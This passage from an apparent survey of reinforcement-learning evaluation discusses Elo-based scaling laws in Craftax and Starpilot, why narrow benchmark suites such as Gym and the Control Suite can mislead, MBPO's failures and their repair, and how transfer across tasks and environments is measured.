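C is the budget in operations. The slope d is 241 and the constant a is −3,186 in Starpilot, while in Craftax they are 224 and −1,987. In Craftax, an agent with ten times the computation of another should therefore win 1/(1 + 10^(−224/400)), or about 78%, of levels. In Starpilot the figure is 80%.

### How accurate the predictions were

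| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ operations | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best Elo at 10¹⁸, from a sweep of model sizes | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Elo at 10¹⁸ with the predicted model size | 1,102.6 | 2,062.8 |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ operations | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹ with the predicted model size | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

At 10¹⁸ operations, the law overestimated the agent's rating by 41 points in Starpilot and underestimated it by 45 in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues convert these errors into win rates, where a perfect prediction would give 50%. An agent with the predicted rating would win about 56% of levels against the real Starpilot agent and about 44% against the real Craftax agent. At 10¹⁹, the law overestimated the rating by about 80 points in both games, equivalent to a win rate of 61%.

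Some of the error at 10¹⁸ could be noise. In Craftax, the predicted model size was only 3% larger than the best one, yet its rating was 25 points lower. In Starpilot, the predicted size was off by 31%, but the rating was only 8 points lower.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted straight lines to mean return against the logarithm of the budget. In Starpilot the line fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller runs. That is good evidence for extrapolating Elo rather than raw return. However, a straight line is a weak comparison because return is known to be uneven, and a more flexible curve might have done better.

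Predicting the gain between the two largest budgets is a harder test than predicting the rating, because a rating of 2,000 includes all the earlier progress to which the law was fitted. The Craftax law predicts a gain of 224 points from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations. The actual gain was 98 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 64% instead of the predicted 78%. In Starpilot, the agents gained 202 of the predicted 241 points.

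The rating at 10¹⁸ is the best from a sweep of ten model widths in Craftax, whereas at 10¹⁹ Zheng and colleagues trained only the width that their law prescribed. With the prescribed width at both budgets, the rating rises by 123 points in Craftax and 210 in Starpilot. Another width or learning rate might have done better at 10¹⁹, so the realised ratings are a lower bound on what that budget can achieve.

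The choice of which agents to rate together, called the league, could also matter, because a Bradley–Terry fit uses every pairing and new members can shift the ratings of old ones. Zheng and colleagues describe the league as the final agents from all runs plus the random one, but don't specify whether it included the agents from the 10¹⁹ runs when they fitted the law. Ten new agents among more than 500 would probably change the ratings only slightly. The Craftax shortfall is therefore more likely to come from a flattening trend, poor settings at the largest budget or chance differences between seeds, but one large run per game isn't enough to tell which.

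The large Craftax run still set a record, with its agents earning 54.0% of the maximum reward of 226, or about 122 points. Zheng and colleagues give 20.6% as the previous best, from *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, a program that Gautier Hamon released in 2024, while *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) gives 18% for Hamon's agent. The new agents trained on 135 billion frames and the old one on 4 billion. At five steps a second, the speed at which Craftax's designers played, 135 billion frames would take more than 800 years to play.

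More experience alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Matthews and colleagues extended the training of their best agent from 1 billion to 10 billion steps, its score barely rose. The larger network and the retuned settings probably contributed, but the two studies also used different algorithms.

### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

In Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the budget. Zheng and colleagues compared two sizes and found that the larger was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵.

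They trace this reversal to a detail of the game. On every floor except the first, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before it can go down to the next. On the first floor the way down is always open, but it lies inside a mountain, so agents learn to fight before they learn to reach it. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting better. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter the dungeon and were avoiding fights on the way. An agent that swaps one skill for another can reuse the same network capacity. The smaller model then has the advantage, because it trains on more frames with the same amount of computation.

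Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) identified in agents that learn several things at once. It requires that learning one skill disturbs another, usually because the skills share parts of a network, and that the agent learns about a skill mainly from its own successes at it.

Schaul and colleagues worked out the simplest case, an agent that faces two situations and has to choose a different action in each. Let J₁ and J₂ be its probabilities of choosing correctly. With one shared parameter, the first probability changes at the rate

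dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

and the rate for J₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, the rates are 0.1025 and −0.0063, so the agent gets worse at the second skill while it improves at the first. Once it has mastered the first, the negative term disappears, but by then J₂ may be very low. At J₂ = 0.01, the agent learns about 80 times more slowly than at 0.1, because it almost never takes the right action and so almost never sees the reward. Its total return stays nearly flat for a long time.

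With eight situations, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each flat stretch lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The flat stretches disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave the agent labelled examples of the correct action, because it no longer had to find that action itself.

The records of Craftax achievements fit this account, but Zheng and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. Matthews and colleagues interpreted the decline in zombie fights as trading small rewards for larger ones, which could be a sensible choice rather than a failure of learning. Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data and checking whether the stalls disappear, which could help distinguish the two.

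The performance law is fitted only from 10¹⁵ operations upward, and the reversal happened below that, so it didn't distort the law. But it does show how a small rule can affect scaling. If the designers had locked the first door like the others, agents would have had to keep fighting, and the smaller model might never have moved ahead. Zheng and colleagues doubt that there is a universal law because of this reversal, and they add that a different learning algorithm could scale differently even in the same game.

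In a second case, from board games, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that Elo in Checkers and Oware rose with model size and then fell for the largest models. A ceiling on skill doesn't explain the fall, because Oware agents with different settings reached higher ratings. Both games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The larger models predicted the results of these positions better but became worse at the early positions that matter more for winning. In Connect Four and Pentago, whose endings are more varied, Elo followed a smooth trend. Learning can therefore be irregular even when performance is measured in Elo, which can remove the unevenness of a reward scale.

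### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating is meaningful only within its league. The Craftax agents' 2,186 points and the Starpilot agents' 1,312 are both distances from random play, but they don't show that the Craftax agents are better at their game, because the available range depends on the game. In Hex, Jones found that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each increase in board size. He could set perfect play to zero on boards up to 9×9 because a program that plays perfectly exists for them, but Craftax has no such reference. Liu and colleagues combine tasks with different scoring units by comparing scores only within each task, which gives an agent one rating for the whole set, but they also warn that rating levels from separately fitted tournaments aren't comparable.

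Elo also discards the size of a win, so an agent that wins 60% of levels by one point and fails badly on the rest ranks above its opponent. The ratings still depend on how the rewards are designed, since changing the value of Craftax's achievements could change which agent wins a level.

Results can even go in a circle. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one level, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three levels, but Elo would rate all three equally. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a multidimensional version of Elo to represent such circles. It also introduces Nash averaging, which prevents duplicate agents or tasks from affecting the result.

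A success rate is easier to understand than an Elo rating. If an agent opens the drawer in 90% of attempts, that score means the same thing whichever other agents are tested. Success rates are less useful near 0% and 100%. None of Matthews and colleagues' agents made progress on the two hardest grades of Craftax achievements, so there was no trend to fit for those grades. Near 100%, large improvements in reliability look small, which is why Hilton and colleagues used the ratio of failures to successes. The logarithm of that ratio works much like an Elo rating, with the task as a fixed opponent.

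Human-normalised scores allow comparisons across games with different units. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in ordinary cases is

normalised score = (agent − random)/(human − random)

Human-normalized scores are scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent as good as the human reference scores 1. In Boxing, where random play averages 0.1 and the human reference is 12.1, a raw score of 6.1 becomes 0.5. Normalization only shifts and rescales the scores, so any jumps and plateaus in a learning curve remain.

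A human-normalised score also depends on which human is the reference. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that world records have a median normalised score of about 4,400%, so an agent that scores 100% can be far below the best people. There is no obvious human score for controlling a simulated cheetah.

A few easy games can also dominate an average of normalised scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as examples and uses the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) shows that the interquartile mean is much less uncertain than the median, which remains quite uncertain even with 50 runs. But the interquartile mean also drops the lowest quarter of scores, and those failures may matter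 in a study of generalisation.

Researchers could give Elo a practical meaning by plotting success rates or returns against the ratings of agents they have already trained. To interpret a forecast above the highest of these ratings, they would have to extend that curve beyond their data. Hilton and colleagues had the same difficulty with intrinsic performance. The Craftax law could predict that agents trained with 10¹⁹ operations would usually beat those trained with 10¹⁸, but not that they would earn 54.0% of the maximum reward.

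## Why results from a narrow suite may not carry over

In the standard control suites, agents learn under similar physics, receive similar kinds of reward and are tested under the same conditions they trained in. Researchers also tune their algorithms on the same tasks they use to report results. An algorithm can therefore depend on features that all the tasks in a suite share, and nobody will notice until someone runs it elsewhere. The clearest case is a popular algorithm that does well on Gym but often learns nothing on the Control Suite.

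### One physics engine, two opposite results

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) adds a learned simulator to SAC in order to learn from fewer real steps. Seven networks learn to predict the next state and the reward that follow each action. MBPO uses them to generate synthetic steps from stored states, and trains the critic and the actor (the network that chooses actions) on a mixture of real and synthetic steps. By default, 95% of each batch is synthetic.

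In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen of the harder Control Suite tasks, using the same settings throughout. On Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on every task. On six of the fifteen Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a randomly initialised policy, while SAC made progress. The results differed even though both suites run on the MuJoCo physics engine and include hoppers and humanoids.

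MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil knew of only two studies that had tried it on the Control Suite. Its long running time may be part of the reason. They estimate that the original program would have needed 104 days on a graphics processor for the six failing tasks, compared with about 4 days for their faster version.

They looked for an explanation in several places:

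- **Another algorithm.** Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also trains on synthetic steps but builds on a different base algorithm, DDPG. It failed on the same six tasks, and learned well once the researchers removed the synthetic steps.
- **Tuning.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks. None worked reliably.
- **Prediction errors.** They replaced the learned model with the real simulator. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks tested it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.
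- **Plasticity loss.** Periodic resets of the actor and critic let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two quadruped tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still on most tasks.

They concluded that the gap was fundamental for this group of algorithms. They didn't extend the conclusion to all algorithms that use learned models, because DreamerV3 also trains its policy inside a learned model and performs very well on the Control Suite.

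### How far the repair went

Later that year, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced much of the failure to two design choices that had not visibly hurt performance on Gym.

One problem was how MBPO learns rewards. Its networks predict the state and the reward together and minimise a single combined error, so they can predict the reward poorly if the two are on very different scales. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, the real rewards were well above zero, but the predicted ones clustered near zero. Since most of each batch was synthetic, the critic learned to assign low values to almost everything the agent did. The fix is to rescale the states and rewards separately before training the networks on them.

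The other was that the networks predict the change in state instead of the next state. This is common and usually sensible, because most quantities change little from one step to the next. But the networks' estimated uncertainty was much higher on the humanoid task than on Gym's walker, and predicting the next state directly reduced it.

Neither repair was enough alone. With both, the algorithm beat SAC on five of the seven failing tasks, all five with humanoids or quadrupeds, and kept MBPO's strong results on all six Gym tasks. Seven of the fifteen tasks count as failures in the follow-up, compared with six in the first study. The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Removing the hopper's touch sensor, whose readings jump on contact, let the repaired algorithm match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

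M2AC and MACURA, two descendants of MBPO, reject synthetic steps when the model is uncertain. Both failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair, so they had inherited a flaw from MBPO that Gym didn't expose.

The diagnosis comes mainly from one task, and several of its graphs show a single seed, but tests of each repair on all seven tasks support it. It may still be incomplete, because in the first study MBPO did not consistently beat SAC even when it used the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The 441 tuning runs varied the size and training of the networks but not what the networks had to predict, so no tuning within that range could have found the repair.

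### Reward style and the end of an episode

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the Gym and Control Suite versions of a one-legged robot, the hopper. In Gym, the hopper gets a reward for staying upright, more for moving forwards, and a penalty for large torques. The episode ends if it falls. The Control Suite's hopper has an extra joint and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If it falls, it gets no reward, but the episode continues to step 1,000. The agent can therefore spend much of its early training on the ground with no reward to learn from.

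With 30 seeds per algorithm, SAC solved the Gym version but struggled on the Control Suite version. MBPO and ALM equalled or beat SAC on Gym but earned no reward on the Control Suite. Voelcker and colleagues then removed Gym's rule that ends episodes early. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before, so the rule can't explain ALM's failure on the Control Suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil list other differences, including joint stiffness, time step length and the numerical method that computes motion. They found no single difference that accounts for all the results.

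The rule for ending an episode can also change what an agent learns. The DIAYN algorithm learns without a task reward, by finding behaviours that a second network can easily tell apart. Its developers reported a variety of moving skills for Gym's hopper. On the Control Suite, Voelcker and colleagues found that the hopper mostly learned to collapse into different fixed poses. Poses are easy to tell apart, and the Control Suite, unlike Gym, does not end the episode when the robot falls. Someone who tested DIAYN only on Gym could credit the algorithm with a result that depended partly on the environment.

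### A few instances and no held-out test

Even a single task usually has many possible versions. A pole can be longer or heavier, and a road junction can have more lanes. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the few versions that researchers choose represent the rest. They trained a separate agent for each version and tested it on that same version. This checks whether the learning algorithm works across versions, which is a more lenient test than requiring one trained agent to handle them all.

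The traffic-signal test used 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each kind is. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple, untuned timer, so anything above 1 is worse than the timer. A learning method called IPPO scored 0.84 on the single intersection its published reputation is based on. Across the full weighted set it scored about 1.7, the worst of the six methods. A tuned timer and a conventional control rule, neither of which learns, beat all four learning methods.

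They found similar changes in standard control tasks, using 576 versions of a cart that balances a pole, 180 of a pendulum and 120 of the half-cheetah. All four algorithms had perfect scores on the usual cart-pole task, but across the family their scores differed, and some did much worse. Part of the drop may come from settings that suit the usual version, but that is also a way a result can fail to carry over.

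Testing every version takes a lot of compute, so Jayawardana and colleagues suggest grouping similar versions and testing one from each group. In the traffic study, this gave reasonably accurate estimates with half as many trained models as there were intersections. This method requires knowing which versions exist and how common they are, which is easier for a city's intersections than for an open-ended world.

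The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate distributions for training, validation and final testing. Researchers should use the validation set, and never the test set, to choose settings. The test set needs more than new seeds. In a communications network, for example, it should include whole scenarios that the agent has never seen, such as link failures or sudden surges in traffic. The usual control-suite protocol has no separate validation or test set.

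Researchers can also overfit as a community, by keeping the ideas that happen to work on a familiar benchmark. *Building2Building* repeats a warning that such gains may not reflect general progress in reinforcement learning. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), however, describes a 2019 analysis of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants can adjust their models after seeing a public ranking. Final rankings on separate test data showed little sign of substantial overfitting. Kaggle's final test data usually resemble the public data, so the analysis is reassuring about reusing one kind of test, but it doesn't show whether gains carry over to a different simulator or reward.

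### Settings tuned on the suite

The largest study of tuning concerns offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without trying actions itself. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 combinations of settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs.

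In 92% of these pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds, and this fell to 83% with outlying settings removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Extra seeds therefore help once a researcher has found good settings, but before that they mostly give a more precise measurement of a badly tuned agent.

Tuning also changed which algorithm looked better. With settings based on published advice, BCQ scored higher than IQL across 49 shared datasets, but after tuning it scored lower. On continuous-control data, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle, so a team that stopped tuning when scores leveled off could publish the wrong ranking.

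The settings that matter most also vary between tasks. For ACT, the strongest algorithm overall on continuous control, the learning rate usually mattered most, but on some tasks the number of actions it predicts at a time mattered more. This is a problem for scaling studies, which often tune small models carefully and then use a formula to choose the settings for large ones. If the formula works for one suite but not another, large models will look worse on the second even if their extra capacity would be just as useful there.

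Some settings come from the software that runs the task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of Atari games in which the player has several lives. By default, two common libraries end the episode when the agent loses one life, and two others continue until the game is over. This choice had a large effect on DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, but papers give the same game name whichever rule they use.

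### Ceilings, full observation and short horizons

Saturation can hide the effect of scale. For example, algorithms with perfect scores on the usual cart-pole task performed differently from one another across the family of cart-pole tasks.

When an agent's score levels off below the maximum, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the task is limiting it. Voelcker and colleagues knew of no algorithm that had earned much more than about 500 out of 1,000 on the Control Suite's hopping task. That could be close to the limit of the robot's body, or there could be a far better way to hop. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, avoid this ambiguity by first choosing a policy and its expected returns, then constructing a control system with random noise for which that policy is optimal. Researchers can then measure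 how far an agent falls short of the best possible result.

The suites also barely test memory or long-range planning. In most of their tasks, the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't need to remember anything. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead (50 simulated seconds for Gym's cheetah) has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent has almost no reason to plan for it.

An agent that sees only part of the state generally can't act optimally from its latest observation alone. Atari agents usually receive the last four processed frames together, which lets them judge how objects are moving. Castro shows that changing the number of frames can greatly change DQN's performance. If a larger network is better mainly because it can use a long history, a suite where agents see the full state would reveal little of that advantage.

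### Deeper networks help one algorithm and not another

The effect of scale can change even when the tasks stay the same. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased network depth from the usual 4 layers to 64 on ten simulated tasks, and to 1,024 on one of them. In each task, a robot has to reach a goal or move an object to one.

They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which one network converts a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training moves the two lists closer together if the agent went on to reach that goal in the same episode, and further apart if the goal comes from a different episode. The distance between the lists indicates how promising an action is for reaching a goal. The agent learns this from its own experience, without a hand-designed reward.

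The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio | Extra steps near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 | 454 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 | 172 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 | 275 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 | 636 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | About 1,000 | 59 |

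Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times, but these ratios depend heavily on how badly the small network did. The humanoid in the big maze has the largest ratio, yet it still spends only 6% of its time near the goal. The arm gains far more steps near the goal, although its ratio is only 2.5.

Performance often jumped at a certain depth instead of rising steadily, so a trend fitted to shallow networks would have missed the jumps. The jump came at 8 layers in one ant maze and at 64 in a humanoid maze. Performance in the humanoid maze kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers, although the 1,024-layer run used only 512 layers in the actor because training became unstable. Training time in that maze rose from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

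The researchers also deepened three methods that learn from temporal-difference errors: SAC, SAC with hindsight experience replay, and TD3 with hindsight experience replay. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. None of the three methods improved beyond 4 layers, and some got worse. A researcher who had tested only SAC on these tasks would have concluded that depth doesn't help. Temporal-difference methods can still benefit from other kinds of scaling, as Fu and colleagues found when they widened the critic.

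Deeper networks gave little benefit on recorded data, even with contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues tested three environments from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. Increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two environments and slightly improved it in the third.

An experiment on the original tasks suggests part of the reason. One network, the collector, gathered all the experience, while a deep learner and a shallow learner trained only on what it gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore seems to help partly because a deeper agent explores more widely and collects better data, which it can't do with a fixed dataset. That would explain a lack of gains on OGBench, but not why deeper networks did worse there.

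All ten tasks in the main comparison come from one suite, and the agents were tested in the environments where they trained. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether deeper networks can combine short routes into longer ones.

### Why more tasks and seeds from one domain don't help

Researchers often respond to doubts about a benchmark by adding tasks or seeds. This can achieve little if every task comes from the same domain, as a short calculation shows.

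Suppose a study measures the benefit of scale as the difference in score between a large and a small model. Let y be the difference measured in domain d, on task t, with seed s:

y = μ + a_d + b_dt + e_dts

The goal is to estimate μ, the average benefit over all the domains of interest. Domain d's difference from that average is a_d, the further difference for task t within the domain is b_dt, and the random variation from seed s is e_dts. We assume that these three terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations σ_a, σ_b and σ_e.

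The study averages y over D domains, T tasks per domain and S seeds per task. The average contains D separate values of a, DT values of b and DTS values of e. The variance of an average of n independent values is the variance of one value divided by n, so

Var(estimate) = σ_a²/D + σ_b²/(DT) + σ_e²/(DTS)

The first term doesn't depend on the number of tasks or seeds, so with one domain it stays at σ_a² however many runs the researchers add.

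As an invented example, suppose σ_a = 10 and σ_b = σ_e = 5, in points on a 100-point scale. With 28 tasks in one domain and 10 seeds per task, the variance is 100 + 25/28 + 25/280 ≈ 101, and its square root, the standard error, is about 10. With the same number of tasks spread over four domains, the variance is 25 + 25/28 + 25/280 ≈ 26.

| Domains | Tasks per domain | Seeds per task | Comparisons of a large and a small model | Standard error |
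|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 10 | 280 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 28 | 100 | 2,800 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 280 | 10 | 2,800 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 280 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6.1 |

Under these assumptions, one comparison in each of four domains is more informative about the average benefit than 2,800 comparisons in a single domain. But with 7 tasks per domain and 10 seeds, the study would need 26 domains to bring the standard error down to 2.

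The researchers might not notice the problem, because they can't estimate σ_a, how much the benefit varies between domains, from only one domain. From the variation among their 28 tasks, they would calculate a standard error of about 1. That figure is correct for the benefit of scale within their domain, but ten times too small for the benefit across domains.

The formula also assumes that the domains are independent draws from the range the researchers care about. Real suites often share a simulator or a reward style, so their differences from the average may be correlated. If the correlation between every pair of domains is ρ, the first term becomes σ_a²[1 + (D − 1)ρ]/D. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error for four domains rises from 5.1 to about 8. Adding the Control Suite to Gym is therefore likely to help less than adding an unrelated suite.

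How much this matters depends on the size of σ_a. If it were 1 instead of 10, the standard error would be 1.4 with one domain and 1.1 with four, and a narrow suite would do nearly as well. Nobody can estimate σ_a from a single suite, but Omi and colleagues' results suggest that differences between groups of tasks are real. They grouped 57 continuous-control datasets by the source of the recorded behaviour, such as people, scripts or trained agents, and compared algorithm rankings between groups. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about 0.17 between sources and 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. If the source made no difference, the two averages should be about equal. Four of the five source groups had only four to eight datasets, so these estimates are noisy.

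Omi and colleagues also drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 datasets. With 10 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their measures 24.7% of the time. This fell to 15.5% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. Larger random subsets are more reliable here because they tend to cover more kinds of data. Adding more recordings of one kind wouldn't improve reliability as much.

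### What narrow suites are good for

Narrow suites are still useful for finding out why an algorithm fails. This requires changing one thing at a time, keeping everything else fixed and repeating the experiment often, which is much easier with a simulated hopper than with a household robot. Voelcker and colleagues, for example, could remove one ending rule and rerun three algorithms with 30 seeds each. Wang and colleagues could give two networks the same experience and so separate the effect of better data from that of greater capacity.

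The repair of MBPO also depended on narrow suites. Gym and the Control Suite are similar enough that researchers could rule out many explanations, and simple enough that they could test each combination of the two repairs on seven tasks. If the algorithm had succeeded on Gym and then failed on a real robot, the cause could have been the cameras, the motors, the floor or many other things. A mechanism is also easier to apply to a new setting than a score, because researchers can check whether the conditions that produce it are present.

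Castro argues that Atari, which many researchers regard as saturated, is still a good place to examine why a method works, because the games are familiar and well studied. He says the field has put too much effort into showing that agents can earn high scores and too little into understanding how they learn. Few people need a program that is superhuman at old video games, so another small improvement in the score matters little. He adds that researchers should state exactly how the software corresponds to the mathematical problem they claim to study, including what the agent observes and when an episode ends.

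Narrow suites are also better for refuting general claims than for establishing them. Six failures on the Control Suite were enough to show that MBPO doesn't reliably improve on SAC, even though it had succeeded on six Gym tasks. A mechanism found on one suite also gives predictions that are easy to test on another. If MBPO fails because its networks neglect small rewards, then shrinking the rewards in a Gym task should reduce its performance much more than SAC's, and rescaling the prediction targets should restore most of the loss.

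## Testing transfer across domains

An agent that has practised many tasks often learns a new one faster than an untrained agent. In some experiments this advantage grows with the size of the model and the number of practice tasks. Whether the advantage extends to open-world settings depends on how different the new task is from the practice tasks. Researchers have mostly tested agents on new tasks from familiar domains.

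### Trajectories, tasks and environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to give an agent more to learn from:

- Trajectory scaling adds more attempts at the same tasks, such as another million steps of the half-cheetah running.
- Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules, such as asking the same cheetah to jump.
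- Environment scaling adds new rules, such as different controls, physics or sensors.

This position paper is mainly about language-model agents that use software tools. It argues that an agent gets better under one set of rules by training on more trajectories and tasks, but learns to adapt to rule changes by training in new environments. Under the paper's definition, a method counts as environment scaling only if it produces a working environment that agents can run repeatedly.

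A change in a simulator's code doesn't always make a new environment. Two simulators might store a robot's position in different units and still send the agent the same observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare environments by what the agent can observe. At each step, the agent's record z consists of an observation, an action and some feedback, such as a reward. The difference between environments E and E′ is

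d(E, E′) = sup D( P(z₁ … z_H | π, E), P(z₁ … z_H | π, E′) ), over all policies π in Π

Π is a set of policies used as probes, each run for H steps. P is the probability distribution of the resulting records, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The "sup" takes the largest difference across the probes. If d is zero, each policy in the set produces the same distribution of records in both environments over H steps.

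Suppose two cupboards look identical, but a push opens one and a pull opens the other. A policy that never touches the door produces the same records with both cupboards, while a policy that pushes opens only one of them. If D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, then d is 0 if Π contains only the first policy and 1 if it contains both. The length of the test also matters, because a 100-step test would miss a motor that overheats after 500 steps.

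In control suites, the feedback can include the reward. The cheetah earns different rewards for running and for jumping, so a direct comparison would treat the two tasks as different environments. Zhang and colleagues count the goal, the constraints, the starting conditions and the check for success as parts of the task. If researchers hold these fixed, the distance between environments is zero when the cheetah and the ground are the same, and positive when the ground is replaced with ice.

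The test can't determine whether a new environment is a new domain, because even making the simulated cheetah slightly heavier gives a positive distance. Researchers still have to decide by comparing the simulators, the interfaces and the kinds of problem.

### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, researchers train two agents on a held-out task, one pretrained on other tasks and one starting from scratch. Let P(n) be the pretrained agent's score after n steps on the held-out task, and S(n) the score of the agent from scratch. Several measures follow:

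- The zero-shot score is P(0), the pretrained agent's score before any training on the task.
- The head start is P(0) − S(0).
- The steps to a threshold are the number of steps an agent needs to reach a chosen score.
- The final score is P(N), where N is the whole training budget for the task. Researchers compare it with S(N).
- Negative transfer occurs when P(n) is lower than S(n), so that pretraining has left the agent worse off than a fresh start with equal data.

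These measures can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Steps on the new task | Pretrained agent | Agent from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 25,000 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 200,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The pretrained agent starts with a score 0.18 higher and reaches 0.6 in half as many steps. A study that stopped at 100,000 steps would report positive transfer on every measure. By 200,000 steps, however, the agent trained from scratch leads by 0.10, and the pretrained agent never reaches 0.8. Plasticity loss or habits from pretraining that help at first but are hard to unlearn could cause this. Since the choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion, researchers should choose it in advance and publish both curves.

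"Equal data" can also mean either equal steps on the new task or equal steps including pretraining. The table counts only steps on the new task, which is reasonable if someone else has already done the pretraining. Otherwise the pretraining steps count as well. If pretraining takes K steps and saves s steps on each new task, it reduces the total number of steps only when there are more than K/s new tasks.

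In scaling studies, the measured benefit of pretraining can also grow just because the baseline gets worse. Suppose the pretrained agent scores 0.7 at every model size, while an agent trained from scratch falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as its network grows. The measured benefit triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, although the pretrained agent is no better. A fair comparison therefore needs both an agent of the same size trained from scratch and the best such agent of any size.

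### More tasks for one body

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, tested whether larger critics help when one agent learns many tasks at once. They used 283 tasks from five benchmarks: Meta-World, the Control Suite, HumanoidBench, Atari and ShadowHand, in which a robot hand manipulates objects. They trained a separate agent on each group of tasks, the largest of which had 85, and used 56 of the 283 tasks only to test transfer.

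For continuous control, their method, BRC, builds on SAC. It uses a much larger critic and gives each task an embedding, a learned list of 32 numbers that identifies the task to the networks. When a critic is trained with the usual squared error, a task with large rewards produces large errors and dominates the updates. BRC instead divides each task's rewards by roughly the highest return seen so far, and its critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible levels of return. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of these changes and attributed about 60% of the improvement to the larger critic.

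On nine HumanoidBench locomotion tasks, agents trained on one task each stopped benefiting from larger networks at about 64 million parameters, while a single agent trained on all nine was still benefiting beyond 250 million. This suggests that single-task studies underestimate the value of large models. But the joint agent also had nine times as much experience, a million steps from each task, so the larger network may have benefited from the amount of data as well as its variety. Training single-task agents for nine million steps would help to separate these effects.

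Nauman and colleagues trained agents on three, six or nine of these tasks, all with the same humanoid body. Scores on the three tasks that every agent trained on rose with the number of training tasks, most clearly for the largest models. The transfer test used three other tasks: running, clearing hurdles and getting through a maze. Only the agents trained on three or six tasks were tested, because the nine-task agent had already trained on all three. Transfer was better with six training tasks than with three, and better with larger models.

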